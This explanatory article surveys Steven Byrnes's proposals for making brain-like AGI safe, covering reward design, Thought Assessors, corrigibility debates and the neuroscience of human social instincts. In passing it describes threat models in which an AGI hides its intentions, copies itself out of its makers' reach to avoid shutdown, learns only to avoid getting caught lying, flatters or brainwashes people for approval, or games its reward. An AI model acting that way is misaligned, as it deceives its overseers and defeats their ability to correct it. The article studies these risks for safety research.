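# Steven Byrnes's two paths to safe brain-like AGI: chosen goals or human social instincts

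## What are the two paths, and what do they assume about the machine?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual work that people, and whole societies, can do. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, studies brain-like AGI, a version that would learn and plan by principles similar to the human brain's. Nobody yet knows how to build one. In his essay series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Byrnes asked how people could use such a machine safely and described two ways to give it good motivations.

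On the path he calls controlled AGI, the designers decide what the machine should be trying to do and then build it so that it tries to do that. The goal might be narrow, such as designing a better solar cell without doing any great damage along the way. It might also be sweeping, such as working out a person's deepest values and acting on them, or it might be plain obedience. Most proposals in the AI safety literature belong here, by Byrnes's reckoning. (The name has nothing to do with "AI control", a separate research agenda about getting useful work out of models that may be untrustworthy.)

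On the path Byrnes calls social-instinct AGI, the designers work out which innate drives lead people to be compassionate and moral, at least some of the time, and write a version of those drives into the machine, preferably without the spite and the lust for power. The machine's particular goals develop from these drives as it gains experience, rather than being chosen by the designers.

The two paths differ in why anyone would trust the resulting AGI. People would trust a controlled AGI because they know its goals, and a social-instinct AGI because they know the process that produced its goals, much as they stand on a crowded railway platform without worrying about what each stranger wants.

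### How a brain-like AGI would come to want something

Both paths rely on a theory of where desires come from. Byrnes updated the theory in January 2026 and summarised the changes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026). He remarks there that a brain-like AGI could want things in the same ordinary sense that a person can want to get out of debt. That desire is a useful example for explaining the theory because nobody is born with it.

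Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. One part, the Learning Subsystem, is chiefly the cortex. It starts out knowing nothing about the world and learns within a lifetime. It builds a world-model, a huge web of concepts about the world and oneself, with no labels that the rest of the brain could read. For example, an adult in debt has a cluster of concepts that amounts to "my debt", including the monthly statement, the interest rate, the lender's phone calls, and a sister's face when she is asked for another loan.

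The Steering Subsystem, meaning the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds the innate drives. It has circuits for pain and hunger and, on Byrnes's account, for social feelings too. It has no circuit for debt, but it can supply good or bad reward as things happen, such as bad reward for a cold flat or for the sense that somebody looks down on you. AI researchers call the rules by which it scores events a reward function. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from such scores. Byrnes thinks the brain runs a "model-based" form of reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented for computers. "Model-based" means that the learner uses its world-model to plan ahead and does more than repeat whatever was rewarded last time.

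The Thought Assessors sit between the two subsystems. Each is a trained predictor that scores a thought or plan on one quality. In a brain, one might predict pain and another food; an engineer could in principle train one to score dishonesty. After enough cold evenings and awkward conversations, these predictors respond to the thought of the debt even when no lender is on the phone. Valence is the overall score that makes a thought attractive or unattractive. "I still owe nine thousand" has negative valence, so the person's attention moves away from it. "By March I could be clear" has positive valence, so the thought stays and the person starts planning. An extra Saturday shift is unappealing in itself, but as a step towards being clear by March it may have positive valence overall, in which case the person goes in to work.

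A year later the same person may have read up on bankruptcy law, or decided that a mortgage is a different sort of thing from a credit-card bill, and what they want may have changed slightly as a result. A brain-like AGI would also go on learning after its makers had put it to work, which is called continual learning, and its concepts and desires would keep shifting. The programmers would choose its source code and what Byrnes calls its childhood environment, but they would not choose the real world it learned from afterward.

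In the debt example, the designers of a controlled AGI would try to give the machine the wish to be out of debt more or less directly, for instance by attaching positive valence to that concept. The designers of a social-instinct AGI would build in something like discomfort and shame, and let the machine learn about debt on its own.

Brain researchers disagree about this picture, especially the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. In what he admits is a caricature of the debate, Byrnes counts on his side the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and writers such as Jeff Hawkins who contrast an "old" brain with a "new" one. He names a 2017 book by George Ellis and Mark Solms as the closest match to his view. Against him he lists most evolutionary psychologists, among them Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, and cognitive scientists such as Joshua Tenenbaum, who think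 the cortex has a good deal of built-in structure. The dispute affects the choice of path because, if evolution built part of human moral sense into the cortex, a perfect copy of the Steering Subsystem would leave that part out, and social-instinct AGI would need more reverse-engineering than Byrnes allows for.

Byrnes also holds that all human desires, including the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from the Steering Subsystem. He argues that if MuZero, a game-playing program, had a reward function that always returned zero, it would make random moves forever and never take up a cause. He also points to rodents, in which researchers have found small groups of hypothalamic cells that orchestrate aggression and others that orchestrate parenting and sociability. Finally, he cites Hume's law, the philosophical claim that nobody can derive an "ought" from premises that are all "is".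 He argues that a cortex that only learned to predict its inputs would have only "is" premises.

These arguments are not equally strong. The rodent work is experimental, but nobody has shown that it extends from rodent parenting to human ideals, though Byrnes "fully expects" that it does. The MuZero case makes it plausible that a learner of this type needs reward from somewhere, but it cannot show that all of the reward in people starts in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

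### Alignment, and why testing stops working

Byrnes defines the technical alignment problem as building an AGI that has the motivations its designers intended. He doesn't specify those motivations because he thinks the right choice is still an open question. Other researchers include a particular motivation in their definition, for example by calling an AI "aligned" if it tries to do what its supervisor currently wants. Under Byrnes's definition, an AGI that only ever wanted to design a solar cell would be aligned if its designers intended that. He distinguishes alignment from safety, which concerns what the AGI does. An AGI is safe if it causes nothing its own designers would consider a catastrophic accident.

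The definition fits controlled AGI better than social-instinct AGI. Designers who specify a goal can at least say what would count as a failure. If they install social instincts instead, they intend something looser, perhaps a decent character, and might have trouble saying whether a particular unforeseen goal counts as a success.

Reinforcement learning researchers get impressive results, but their programs often misbehave, typically by finding a loophole in the reward. When that happens, the researchers switch the agent off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes thinks this trial and error works well today and will keep working for some time. He wants theory in advance because he expects trial and error to fail once an agent plans well enough in the real world to get around it. An AGI that wanted something its programmers did not want, and understood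 that they would switch it off or edit it if they noticed, could hide its intentions while it gathered resources and copied itself somewhere out of their reach.

The argument applies only if the AGI has consequentialist preferences, which are preferences about how the world turns out rather than how one acts now. An agent that cares about what happens next year has a reason to protect its ability to influence it. Byrnes does not think that every possible mind has such preferences, or that a powerful mind must have only these. People have a mixture, and they still built science and a world economy. But he sees no way to drop consequentialist preferences altogether, because an AGI without them would get little done, and a less careful company would soon overtake its makers.

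This is a forecast based on how planning works, since no agent has yet permanently broken the loop. If it is right, demonstrations would improve and profits would grow right up to the level of ability at which the method fails, so developers would get no warning from these results. They would need to get the motivations right before then. Byrnes pictures them looking at a slot in their source code labelled "reward function", knowing that the wrong contents would produce an AGI indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies. Nobody yet knows what the right contents are.

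### The fork between 2021 and 2026

The two paths began as entries in a survey of possible approaches to controlling an AGI. Byrnes wrote it in 2021, when he was spending about a day a week on the whole problem. The survey covered corrigibility (an AI's disposition to help its overseers and accept their correction), ways of reading an AI's goals from its internal workings, debates between AIs, and several other ideas, many of which he thought poor. Towards the end, he described human-like social instincts as a self-contained potential path to success and, after some wavering, said he felt fairly good about them.

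The 2022 series turned the list into two paths. In the twelfth post, Byrnes defined them as controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI. He discussed how the brain might build social instincts in the thirteenth, and speculated about how to control an AGI's goals in the fourteenth. He warned readers that these posts were less well thought out than the earlier ones because they were near the limits of his knowledge.

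Byrnes did not ask anyone to choose between the paths, partly because they can overlap. A team making a social-instinct AGI might use the methods of controlled AGI while debugging it, and a team that had installed a narrow task might add social instincts as a safeguard against wildly unexpected behaviour. Work on how human instincts operate could also suggest new ways of installing goals. He also argued that nobody knows whether either path is feasible. Controlled AGI might be impossible, since nature offers no example of it, whereas the existence of human beings gives some encouragement for the other path. It is also not yet known which result would be more desirable, and he expected the advantages and drawbacks to become clearer as researchers filled in the details.

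In *My AGI safety research* (2025), his December review of the year, Byrnes restated controlled AGI as "Plan Type 1", in which designers plant desires they like in the AGI and hope that these last, and social-instinct AGI as "Plan Type 2", in which they intervene further upstream, on the reward function. He now thought both plans had severe, possibly insoluble problems, and he had no better idea to offer. He had also come to see them as two points on a spectrum rather than wholly different plans. That supports his earlier point that they can overlap, but it weakens the case for pursuing both as a hedge, because plans on one spectrum may share some faults and so fail together.

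The January 2026 revision kept the two paths and added a research programme called "reward function design". Byrnes complains that reinforcement learning researchers have always cared far more about how to maximise a reward function than about what the function should be. He wants a field devoted to what it should be, partly because he thinks AI theory still lacks the vocabulary to explain how human social instincts have the effects they do. He expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, but says it could take less time or more.

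### Will AGI be brain-like at all?

A critic can accept all of this and still reject the premise that AGI will be a reinforcement learner resembling the brain, and not a descendant of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. Byrnes guesses that language models will level off short of AGI, and he defends his work partly as insurance, since few people are preparing for the brain-like case. In the 2026 revision, he argues that a language model gets most of its ability from imitation learning. It learns to predict human text and then produces what it predicts, which turns observation directly into behaviour in a way he finds nowhere in biology. He claims this is why such models can mostly follow instructions in a common-sense way, and also why they cannot work things out far beyond existing human knowledge, as human societies have done. He thinks the benefit and the limit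 are inseparable, which would mean that brain-like AGI cannot have the benefit. As a thought experiment, he proposes removing all linear algebra from a model's training data and then putting the textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that the model could never build on them, because its weights don't change as it reads. Nobody has run the experiment. Some developers are more hopeful about continual learning, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as having "some evidence" that it is easier than it looks.

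AI's mathematical results in 2026 are hard to reconcile with the strong form of this claim. Frontier systems have become "superhuman" at solving open problems, writes djbinder (2026) in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, and on 20 November an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis. Lucky finds of a counterexample made up only 21% of the 372 results that OpenAI released in October, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) in *On mass-produced math*. Byrnes has noted that people invented mathematics without proof assistants, whereas the AI system he was discussing could use Lean, a program that checks proofs, to find out what was true. Complete Lean certificates accompany 42% of OpenAI's results, but these let people check the proofs without showing how the model found them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the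 mathematician Roman Sauer called two of the solutions "deeply creative" and recognised in both a trick from his own papers, as one would expect of a system that recombines human ideas extremely well. Sauer says that mathematicians often work from a few tricks too. A narrower claim could still be true, that language models cannot go on inventing whole new bodies of concepts with nothing outside to check them. The newest models have also been trained with reinforcement learning on top of imitation, and if the new ability comes from that training, Byrnes's argument suggests that some of the safety benefit of imitation may be disappearing. On 4 December 2026, in that year's *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) repeated with "minor updates" his premise that the brain's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful.

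## Can programmers give an AGI a goal of their choosing?

In the fourteenth post of his series, Byrnes assumes that AGI will be brain-like and that its designers have already agreed on what it should want, and he considers how they could make it want that. He knows of no good plan for this and believes nobody else has one either. The arguments for and against each of his suggestions rest mostly on reasoning about how learning algorithms work and what people are like.

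### Scoring each thought

According to Byrnes, evolution determined what a human's Thought Assessors predict, such as sugar, cortisol and goosebumps. Programmers could choose different things for an AGI's assessors to predict. Some assessors would be for safety, scoring whether a plan is helpful, leaves the AGI's own code and motives alone, deceives or hurts nobody, has a low impact, and resembles what an ethical person might plausibly do. The last criterion is there because when designers forbid one bad plan, an agent tends to find the nearest bad plan they forgot to forbid. Scoring plans on their resemblance to ethical conduct works more like a list of what is permitted, though Byrnes doubts that it would be enough alone.

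Other assessors would concern the task, such as "this plan will lead to a better solar panel". Byrnes thinks an AGI with only these would be an obvious catastrophe. They may be unnecessary, because an AGI that wants to help a supervisor who wants better solar panels will work on solar panels anyway. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued for roughly this approach. Byrnes would still like separate safety scores, which programmers could reweight while the AGI runs.

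Many more assessors would only report to the programmers. Byrnes suggests 30,000 of them, one for each word in the dictionary, to detect whether the current thought relates to that word. He doesn't know how much computing power this would take, but thinks it possible that even ten million assessors would add only 1%. He also warns against expecting too much from attempts to read an AGI's mind. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he points out that a charismatic salesperson relies on thousands of habits that are hard to put into words, and that an AGI's world-model would have millions of entries, which would keep changing while people studied them.

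To choose between plans, the AGI needs a single overall score. Byrnes thinks that adding up the separate scores is probably a bad idea. Suppose, with invented numbers, that plan A scores 0.9 for honesty, 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.9 for helpfulness, while plan B scores 0.1, 0.1 and 5.0. Addition gives A 2.6 and B 5.2, so the AGI picks a dishonest and harmful plan because its helpfulness score is so high. A rule that every score must reach 0.5 would reject B. Byrnes also suggests diminishing returns, so that an enormous score on one quality counts for little more than a good one, but the returns must diminish steeply. If the AGI added the square roots of the scores, B would still win by 2.87 to 2.79, whereas with logarithms A would win easily. No formula helps if the scores themselves are wrong, for example if a well-hidden lie gets 0.9 for honesty.

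### Learning "I must not deceive"

Each assessor learns from labelled examples. Byrnes's obvious first idea is to have the AGI watch a lot of YouTube videos, labelled wherever somebody is being honest, getting hurt, and so on. The programmers would then switch off the labels and freeze the assessors before sending the AGI out to work. They might bring the AGI back for more videos as its world-model grew.

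An AGI that watches a video of Alice deceiving Bob can learn that this is deception, and even come to dislike it, without becoming reluctant to deceive people itself. Byrnes calls this the first-person problem. It would be good for an AGI to dislike being deceptive. But if it dislikes it when *people* are deceptive, it has a reason to act against them, and Byrnes would want somebody to shut it off before it escaped and killed everyone.

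Byrnes wants early AGIs to be bothered much more by "this is my fault" than by "this happened", because such a machine would presumably be cautious and do nothing when in doubt. One argument for impersonal values instead is that people who think too much about their own part in things spend a lot of effort claiming credit and avoiding blame, which Byrnes also dislikes.

Byrnes has no firm solution. Interpretability tools might reveal how the AGI represents itself, and programmers could then attach the aversion to that representation. Human social instincts may offer a clue, since they somehow turn "everyone in my friend group is wearing green lipstick" into "I want to be wearing green lipstick". Byrnes wrote a series of essays in 2024 partly to work this out, but ended up with only a vague idea that he has little hope for. One reader suggested showing the AGI labelled videos of itself, so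 that it would try to act in ways that human viewers would call honest. But this would train the AGI on the viewers' opinion of its honesty, and viewers can be fooled.

The fallback is to let the AGI act and label its actions, which is dangerous and has the same weakness. People can mark down only the lies they notice, so their labels fit "I must not get caught lying" at least as well as "I must not lie". In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes argues that the AGI would learn to avoid getting caught first, because getting caught immediately and visibly annoys a human. If he is right, stopping the training early would not help. He had earlier allowed that an AGI averse to both lying and getting caught might be good enough.

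### The plan for mediocre alignment

In 2023 Byrnes combined the most obvious of these ideas into what he called a "plan for mediocre alignment". The plan avoids the first-person problem by using a goal that the AGI can learn about by watching others, such as "human flourishing". But this is an impersonal goal, a kind he had been wary of.

Byrnes illustrates the plan with a teenager who is completely won over when their hero declares that the moon is wonderful. The teenager gazes at the moon, collects moon-themed cards, perhaps volunteers as an astronaut, and would be horrified if a supervillain planned to blow it up. In his terms, the concept "moon" now has strong positive valence, and thoughts that include the moon take on some of that valence.

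With an AGI, the programmers would first let it learn enough language to have the concept of human flourishing. Then they would look for the pattern of activity that stands for the concept, perhaps by seeing what becomes active when people in videos use the words, and check that they had not found the pattern for "somebody saying 'human flourishing' on YouTube". Next they would directly set this concept's valence very high and let the valence of everything else fall towards zero. Useful habits such as recharging the battery would regain some valence because they serve flourishing. Finally, the programmers would adjust the learning rules so that the desire for flourishing could never fade and no other desire could rival it.

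Programmers must make the edit after the AGI understands the concept but before it is both able and willing to undermine their plans. Byrnes hopes there will be a gap between these two points, and thinks that confining the AGI, or starting it on purely passive learning, could help.

Byrnes thinks the AGI would not persuade itself that everyone was flourishing, because it would judge any plan for self-deception by its present values. Similarly, a person who loves the moon doesn't want to start believing that a paper disc on the ceiling is the moon. A reader objected that people do this sort of thing all the time, as when someone who values harmony ends up merely avoiding arguments. Byrnes agreed that an AGI could act on short-term desires at the expense of its long-term ones, or fail through ignorance, but he considered these problems different from self-deception.

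He said in 2023 that he didn't know whether the plan would lead to a good future. It was, more or less, what he would try if somebody published a working brain-like AGI the next day. That made him more hopeful than Nate Soares, who by Byrnes's reading was at least 90% sure that developers would get nowhere near the goal they intended. A warmer assessment appears in *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes*, where Byrnes's plan is one of two that stand out as more specific and practical than the rest. ("Taxes" here are the extra costs of making an AI safe.)

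### When the concept stops fitting the world

A concept in a world-model is a loose bundle of associations, and no possible future matches the bundle for "human flourishing" perfectly. A very powerful AGI that searched for the best match might find a future its makers would hate. It might stop human society from ever changing, because change would make the match worse. It might also replace people with an endless game of *The Sims*, which is a bad match for flourishing but perhaps a better one than the AGI could achieve with real people.

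Byrnes explains in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* why these outcomes sound absurd. "Flourishing" partly just means "good", so people decide whether a strange future counts as flourishing by consulting their own moral reactions. Those reactions make the word seem to extend easily to new cases. An AGI without them would have only its associations with the word to go on.

Chatbots look like a counterexample because they give sensible answers about bizarre science-fiction futures. Byrnes replies that these cases aren't really new to the model, since the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He says truly new cases will arise, just as today's world would be new to an ancient Egyptian. A commenter was less sure, and suggested that people learn much of their morality from culture and that Claude already uses intuitions from its training to reason about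 unusual cases. That is evidence that a machine can learn human moral judgements without human drives. But a chatbot judges cases that other people describe, whereas an AGI pursuing flourishing without limit would seek out whatever best fit its concept of flourishing, including any case where that concept was badly wrong.

One remedy is to keep refining the concept as the world and the AGI's understanding of it change, which the researcher Stuart Armstrong calls concept extrapolation. The AGI would have to notice edge cases and respond to them sensibly. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that it could notice them. A simple monitoring program could watch for assessors that become very uncertain or start to disagree in new ways. It could also watch for a plan that alternately seems good and bad as the AGI considers different aspects of it, much as a person feels torn. Byrnes has no good answer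 for how the AGI should respond once it detects an edge case.

The AGI could refuse to act in edge cases. Whenever the monitor detected one, it would force the valence of the current thought negative, and the AGI would drop the plan. An AGI that sometimes freezes isn't dangerous unless it is controlling something like an aeroplane in an emergency, and it could still invent things. But if it froze at nearly everything, its programmers would make it less cautious until it did some work, and it might then no longer be cautious enough to be safe.

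A fixed routine for asking for help would avoid some of this. The monitor would halt the AGI and print out its internal activity. Programmers would then work out what the AGI had been thinking about and enter the right valence by hand. Byrnes doubts that they would have the tools, speed or staff to keep up. When an image classifier is confused, people can look at the picture, but an AGI's puzzling thought may not correspond to anything they can look at.

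Alternatively, the AGI could *want* to ask when in doubt, like a person who sincerely wants to help. It could then use all its intelligence to spot doubtful cases and explain them. But the monitor was meant to protect against the AGI having the wrong motives, and this protection would itself depend on one of its motives. "Ask when in doubt" is also a learned concept with its own edge cases. For example, the supervisor might be drunk or dead, or the AGI might ask a leading question.

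### Would a helpful AGI correct itself?

Christiano argued in 2017 that an AGI that wants to be helpful would also want to have the preferences that people would like it to have, so it would keep editing its own preferences in that direction. He described "a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes", like a bowl in which a ball rolls to the bottom wherever it starts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is much more pessimistic, expects powerful AGIs to have consequentialist preferences and thinks these are incompatible with corrigibility, because such an agent would resist correction.

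Byrnes accepts neither argument. Against Christiano, he says some ideas are too sensitive, such as what it means for a person to want something. If that idea drifted, the AGI would presumably check its preferences against the drifted version and find nothing wrong. Against Yudkowsky, he says a mixture of consequentialist and other preferences, such as people have, can be stable. For example, a campaigner halfway through a disarmament project would refuse a meditation workshop that would leave them at peace with the world as it is. Yet people also welcome many changes in their desires over the decades and see them as growing wiser. This shows that resistance to change isn't inevitable in an intelligent agent, but it is weaker evidence about an AGI, which could edit its own code far more easily than people can operate on their brains.

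Byrnes was uncertain but leaning pessimistic in the fourteenth post. He is harsher in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), which presents a debate between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist says that an AGI that seeks people's immediate approval will flatter them, and that one that seeks their eventual approval will brainwash them. The pessimist adds that an AGI that takes pride in being helpful will still flatter, since most people don't find it helpful to be told repeatedly that they are wrong. The optimist replies that a flatterer can be useful on tasks whose results people can check. The pessimist answers that no such task would protect the world from somebody else's dangerous AGI.

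The pessimist also calls the basin of attraction "wishful thinking". Speaking for himself, Byrnes concludes that going for corrigibility seems "strictly worse and harder" than building an AGI that wants to find out the truth and share it. He expects the truth-seeking plan to fail too, and his comparison of the two depends partly on how urgently he thinks the world would need protection.

### Should the assessors go on learning?

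Many of these difficulties depend on whether programmers let an AGI's desires keep changing as it learns. Somebody who hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala changes their beliefs but not their desires, whereas somebody who tries a new activity and loves it acquires a new desire. An AGI must keep updating its beliefs to get anything important done, but programmers could in principle stop or limit changes to its desires.

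If the programmers let the assessors keep updating, the AGI's desires will fit the labels or rewards ever more closely, including any mistakes and loopholes. Byrnes gives the example of an AGI that is rewarded for good human feedback and gets it by kidnapping people's families. If the programmers freeze the assessors, the AGI's concepts will keep changing, and eventually a high score for honesty may not mean what it used to. Byrnes calls this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma".

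This is how Byrnes came to see the two paths as points on one spectrum. At one end is an agent whose desires never stop adapting to its reward, and at the other is the plan for mediocre alignment, in which programmers install a desire and then allow almost nothing to compete with it. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes realised that human social instincts, as he understands them, also limit the updating. He hypothesises that people learn to recognise another person's feelings from people they can see and hear, and that the brain pauses this learning when nobody is there. That would help explain why most people don't gradually learn to cheat their absent friends, although they could often get away with it. Byrnes remained unhappy with the options, writing that December, "I kinda think the whole spectrum stinks."

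In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he takes back part of the idea. He now thinks that pausing the updates does not make anyone kind, and by itself leads to things like phobias. Kindness requires a reward for the right thing, such as the belief that somebody else is happy. The two paths may therefore differ in more than their places on the spectrum. On the dilemma, he leans towards letting the updates continue, as they do in human life, and trusting the AGI to use foresight to preserve the values that matter to it, which takes him further from the mediocre plan.

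### Proving what an AGI wants

Byrnes would love to prove that a given AGI is motivated to be honest. He thinks that probably nobody can, because the proof would have to establish what the parts of a vast, unlabelled and changing world-model mean. One idea is to match those parts with a world-model that people can read, such as Cyc, a database of common-sense concepts, but he expects the match to be imprecise and incomplete. His "faintest glimmer of hope" is that computers can learn to translate between two languages without being shown any translations, which suggests that similar internal structure can reveal shared meaning.

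Another idea is to begin with exact definitions of things in the world. Byrnes associated this with the researcher John Wentworth, and objected that honesty, or even daytime, is hard to describe in terms of objects in three-dimensional space. Wentworth replied in the comments that his "natural abstractions" need not be objects in one place. He considers a concept natural largely because the same information turns up in many parts of the world. Bright light outside a house is good evidence of bright light outside the office, and "daytime" names what such measurements have in common. If corrigibility turned out to be natural in this sense, designers might not need rigorous definitions of many other human concepts.

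To judge a plan for a new technology, an AGI needs opinions about the world that the technology would create, and Byrnes worried that its concepts might no longer pick out the right things there. Wentworth expected any new concepts to be of a kind that people could understand, as somebody from a desert tribe could understand snow. Byrnes then asked how he would decide whether to care about "ems", human minds running on computers. He would try analogies, maybe read some philosophy, and most of all probe his own innate "caring" reactions. An AGI that decided in the same way would be a social-instinct AGI.

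Wentworth answered that the AI would not need human drives, only a model of human reasoning good enough to work out how much people would value an em. To Byrnes, this sounded like writing a social-instinct AGI and calling it a subroutine. If the subroutine never wanted anything bad or stupid, the outer AI would be redundant. If it did, the outer AI might not be able to recognise the problem and stop it.

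Wentworth's counterexample was a person who designs a cheap fusion generator and never considers whether it could be used to make a bomb. This person's values are fine, but they don't know what to ask, so a powerful AI should be able to use human values without copying the rest of human reasoning. Byrnes thought that training and outside critics would help inventors with such oversights, and that no AI would foresee everything.

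They never settled it, and Byrnes later said that they had been talking past each other. The main question is whether whatever generates human values can be separated from the rest of human thought. Wentworth expected that it could, "weakly, not confidently". If so, programmers might let an AGI consult human values without giving it human drives. If not, controlled AGI may need much of the same work as social-instinct AGI. By 2025 Byrnes was asking for a concept that would stay precise in any future the AGI could bring about, be safe to pursue single-mindedly, and help society withstand rogue AGIs, but he knew of no concept that met all three requirements.

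Byrnes had ended the fourteenth post "pretty stumped", and kept putting much of his effort into social instincts because that path seemed "somewhat less doomed". His pessimism was about finding a solution that people could trust in advance. He was unsure whether a poor solution, such as an AGI with an all-consuming desire for human flourishing, would wipe out humanity or bring about a pretty awesome future. He has become gloomier about the mediocre plan since 2023, and added in his 2025 review that he was unnerved by a motivation system so different from that of any agent that has ever existed. He names several people who seem more hopeful: Armstrong about extending concepts to new cases, and Wentworth and the researchers working on "guaranteed safe AI" about understanding the world-model rigorously.

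## How could human social instincts be built into an AGI?

Building human social instincts into a machine requires first working out how they operate in people. On Byrnes's account of the brain, they are hard to explain because the cortex starts without knowledge. The thought "my friend is sad" is a pattern of activity that gets its meaning through learning, so the genome cannot contain a rule connecting that pattern to an innate reaction. Yet people react to the thought at once. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), the thirteenth post of his series. Even if the brain learns the connection during life, its learning algorithm needs a signal that indicates when the connection is right.

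Imprinting in goslings is a simple example of a social instinct. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object and then follows it around. Byrnes suggests that a crude innate detector responds to anything roughly mother-like, and that each response trains a Thought Assessor to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at. After the critical period, the training stops permanently. Goslings have imprinted on boots and boxes because the detector is crude, but in nature the object is almost always the mother. Byrnes offers this example as practice in thinking about the circuits behind social instincts, and admits that he hasn't read much about geese.

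A friend's disappointment is harder to detect, because it may show only in a flat tone of voice. Byrnes proposed in 2022 that the cortical pattern for "his stomach is getting punched" overlaps with the one for "my stomach is getting punched". A Thought Assessor that has learned to predict a cringe from one's own punches would therefore respond weakly to somebody else's. He calls this weak response a "transient empathetic simulation". It is fast and involuntary, and it need not lead to kindness, since simulating a rival's misery can be delightful. But he had only rough ideas about how innate circuits could tell another person's feeling from one's own, or why people don't gradually stop cringing at punches that never land on them.

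### A friend's disappointment, step by step

Byrnes proposed a fuller mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). Suppose Tom promised to help his friend Maya move house and forgot. On Monday she turns to him and says, "I waited until noon."

Maya's face and voice trigger innate detectors in Tom's brainstem, which respond to simple patterns of shape, movement and sound. The detectors switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of one's own species). They also draw Tom's eyes and attention to Maya, so he stops daydreaming about lunch and starts thinking about her and the move.

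The flag then briefly cuts off Tom's attention to his own body. Normally his cortex's concepts for feelings have to match the signals from his body, which is comfortable now. For a fraction of a second, they can instead match everything else on his mind (Maya, her flat voice and the van she loaded alone), and the concept that fits best is disappointment.

One of Tom's Thought Assessors has learned over his lifetime to predict his own displeasure from these same concepts, so it now signals displeasure. It learns only while he is attending to his own body, so Maya's feelings can trigger it without retraining it. His innate circuits now receive a displeasure signal and a flag indicating that he is thinking about another person. When both are on, the circuits treat the displeasure as hers.

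Tom sees Maya as a friend, so her displeasure gives him negative reward. Byrnes thinks the brain has an innate setting that runs from friend to enemy. If Tom saw Maya as an enemy, her displeasure would give him positive reward, and he would enjoy it. The size of the reward depends on physiological arousal, a momentary jump in alertness that reflects how much seems to be at stake. Tom might feel equally warm towards his boss and his neighbour but still react more strongly to his boss's feelings.

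The reward makes Tom dislike the thought that Maya is disappointed in him, so he will want to make it up to her. That night the thought alone makes him wince, because other Thought Assessors have learned to switch on the flag even when nobody is there. Byrnes argues that a brain needs this kind of generalisation, because if only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, people would learn to deal with spiders by closing their eyes.

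Innate circuits can respond to a feeling such as pain or pleasure because they already have signals for these, but they could not use the information that Maya is looking at a saxophone. Byrnes therefore predicts that social instincts can react directly only to what other people seem to feel, never to what they see or think.

### How one circuit could produce sympathy and approval

If Tom overhears Maya crying on the phone, the circuit makes him want her to feel better. Byrnes calls this Sympathy Reward. When Maya looks Tom in the eye, she is almost certainly thinking about him, and eye contact is also one of the strongest triggers of his circuit. After many such moments, Tom wants people to feel good when they think about *him*, which is Approval Reward. The circuit needs no extra part to detect what Maya thinks of Tom. Including the enemy setting, there are four kinds of reward.

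| | The other person has something else in mind | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to like you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes uses Sympathy Reward to explain why people help their friends, why a principle such as "prevent suffering" seems appealing, and why people can be callous. If somebody's suffering makes you feel bad, you can get relief by helping them, but also by looking away or persuading yourself that they are an enemy, unimportant, or fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever keep looking than that they look away. He explains this partly through Approval Reward, since it is pleasant to imagine others admiring your compassion.

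*Social drives 2* (2025) covers the desire for credit and status, the fear of blame, and the habit of following norms. Byrnes says thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds because they want approval from people they look up to. He traces pride to the same desire, since imagining how one would look to an admired person gives a small dose of the reward. He guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day.

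A commenter doubted that Approval Reward could explain why people punish those who break norms. The commenter argued that punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes replied that people first get angry at those who make their lives worse, for reasons unrelated to approval. Everyone notices the pattern, and then people can show off their values by getting angry at the right people. The commenter found this plausible but still wanted to know what turns somebody from a friend into an enemy, which Byrnes hasn't worked out in detail.

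Some people are very compassionate and care little about status, while others are the reverse. This also seems hard to explain if one circuit produces both drives, since they might then rise and fall together. Byrnes answers that the balance between them depends on when the circuit fires. For example, a woman who hardly reacts to a voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact would mostly learn to want approval. He tentatively predicts that people with generally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, care more about status relative to compassion, but he hasn't checked. Without such tests, the theory can fit almost any mixture of the two drives.

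### What researchers have observed

Some parts of Byrnes's proposal are well supported. Nearly all animals behave differently towards their own species than towards anything else, so they must have some way of detecting their own kind. Besides the rodent work on aggression and parenting, Byrnes cites Liu and colleagues, who described a hypothalamic circuit that regulates the need for company and is related to loneliness. None of these studies tests his account of empathy.

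Two rat experiments come closer to evidence of compassion. Márquez and colleagues (2015) found that rats in a T-shaped maze would choose the arm that helped another rat. Bartal and colleagues (2014) found that rats released others from restraints but, in Byrnes's summary, only when they felt friendly towards the trapped rat. That fits a circuit with a friend setting but, as Byrnes points out, it also fits simpler explanations, such as an innate reward for hearing another rat's happy squeak. He could find no evidence on whether rats go out of their way to harm rats they hate.

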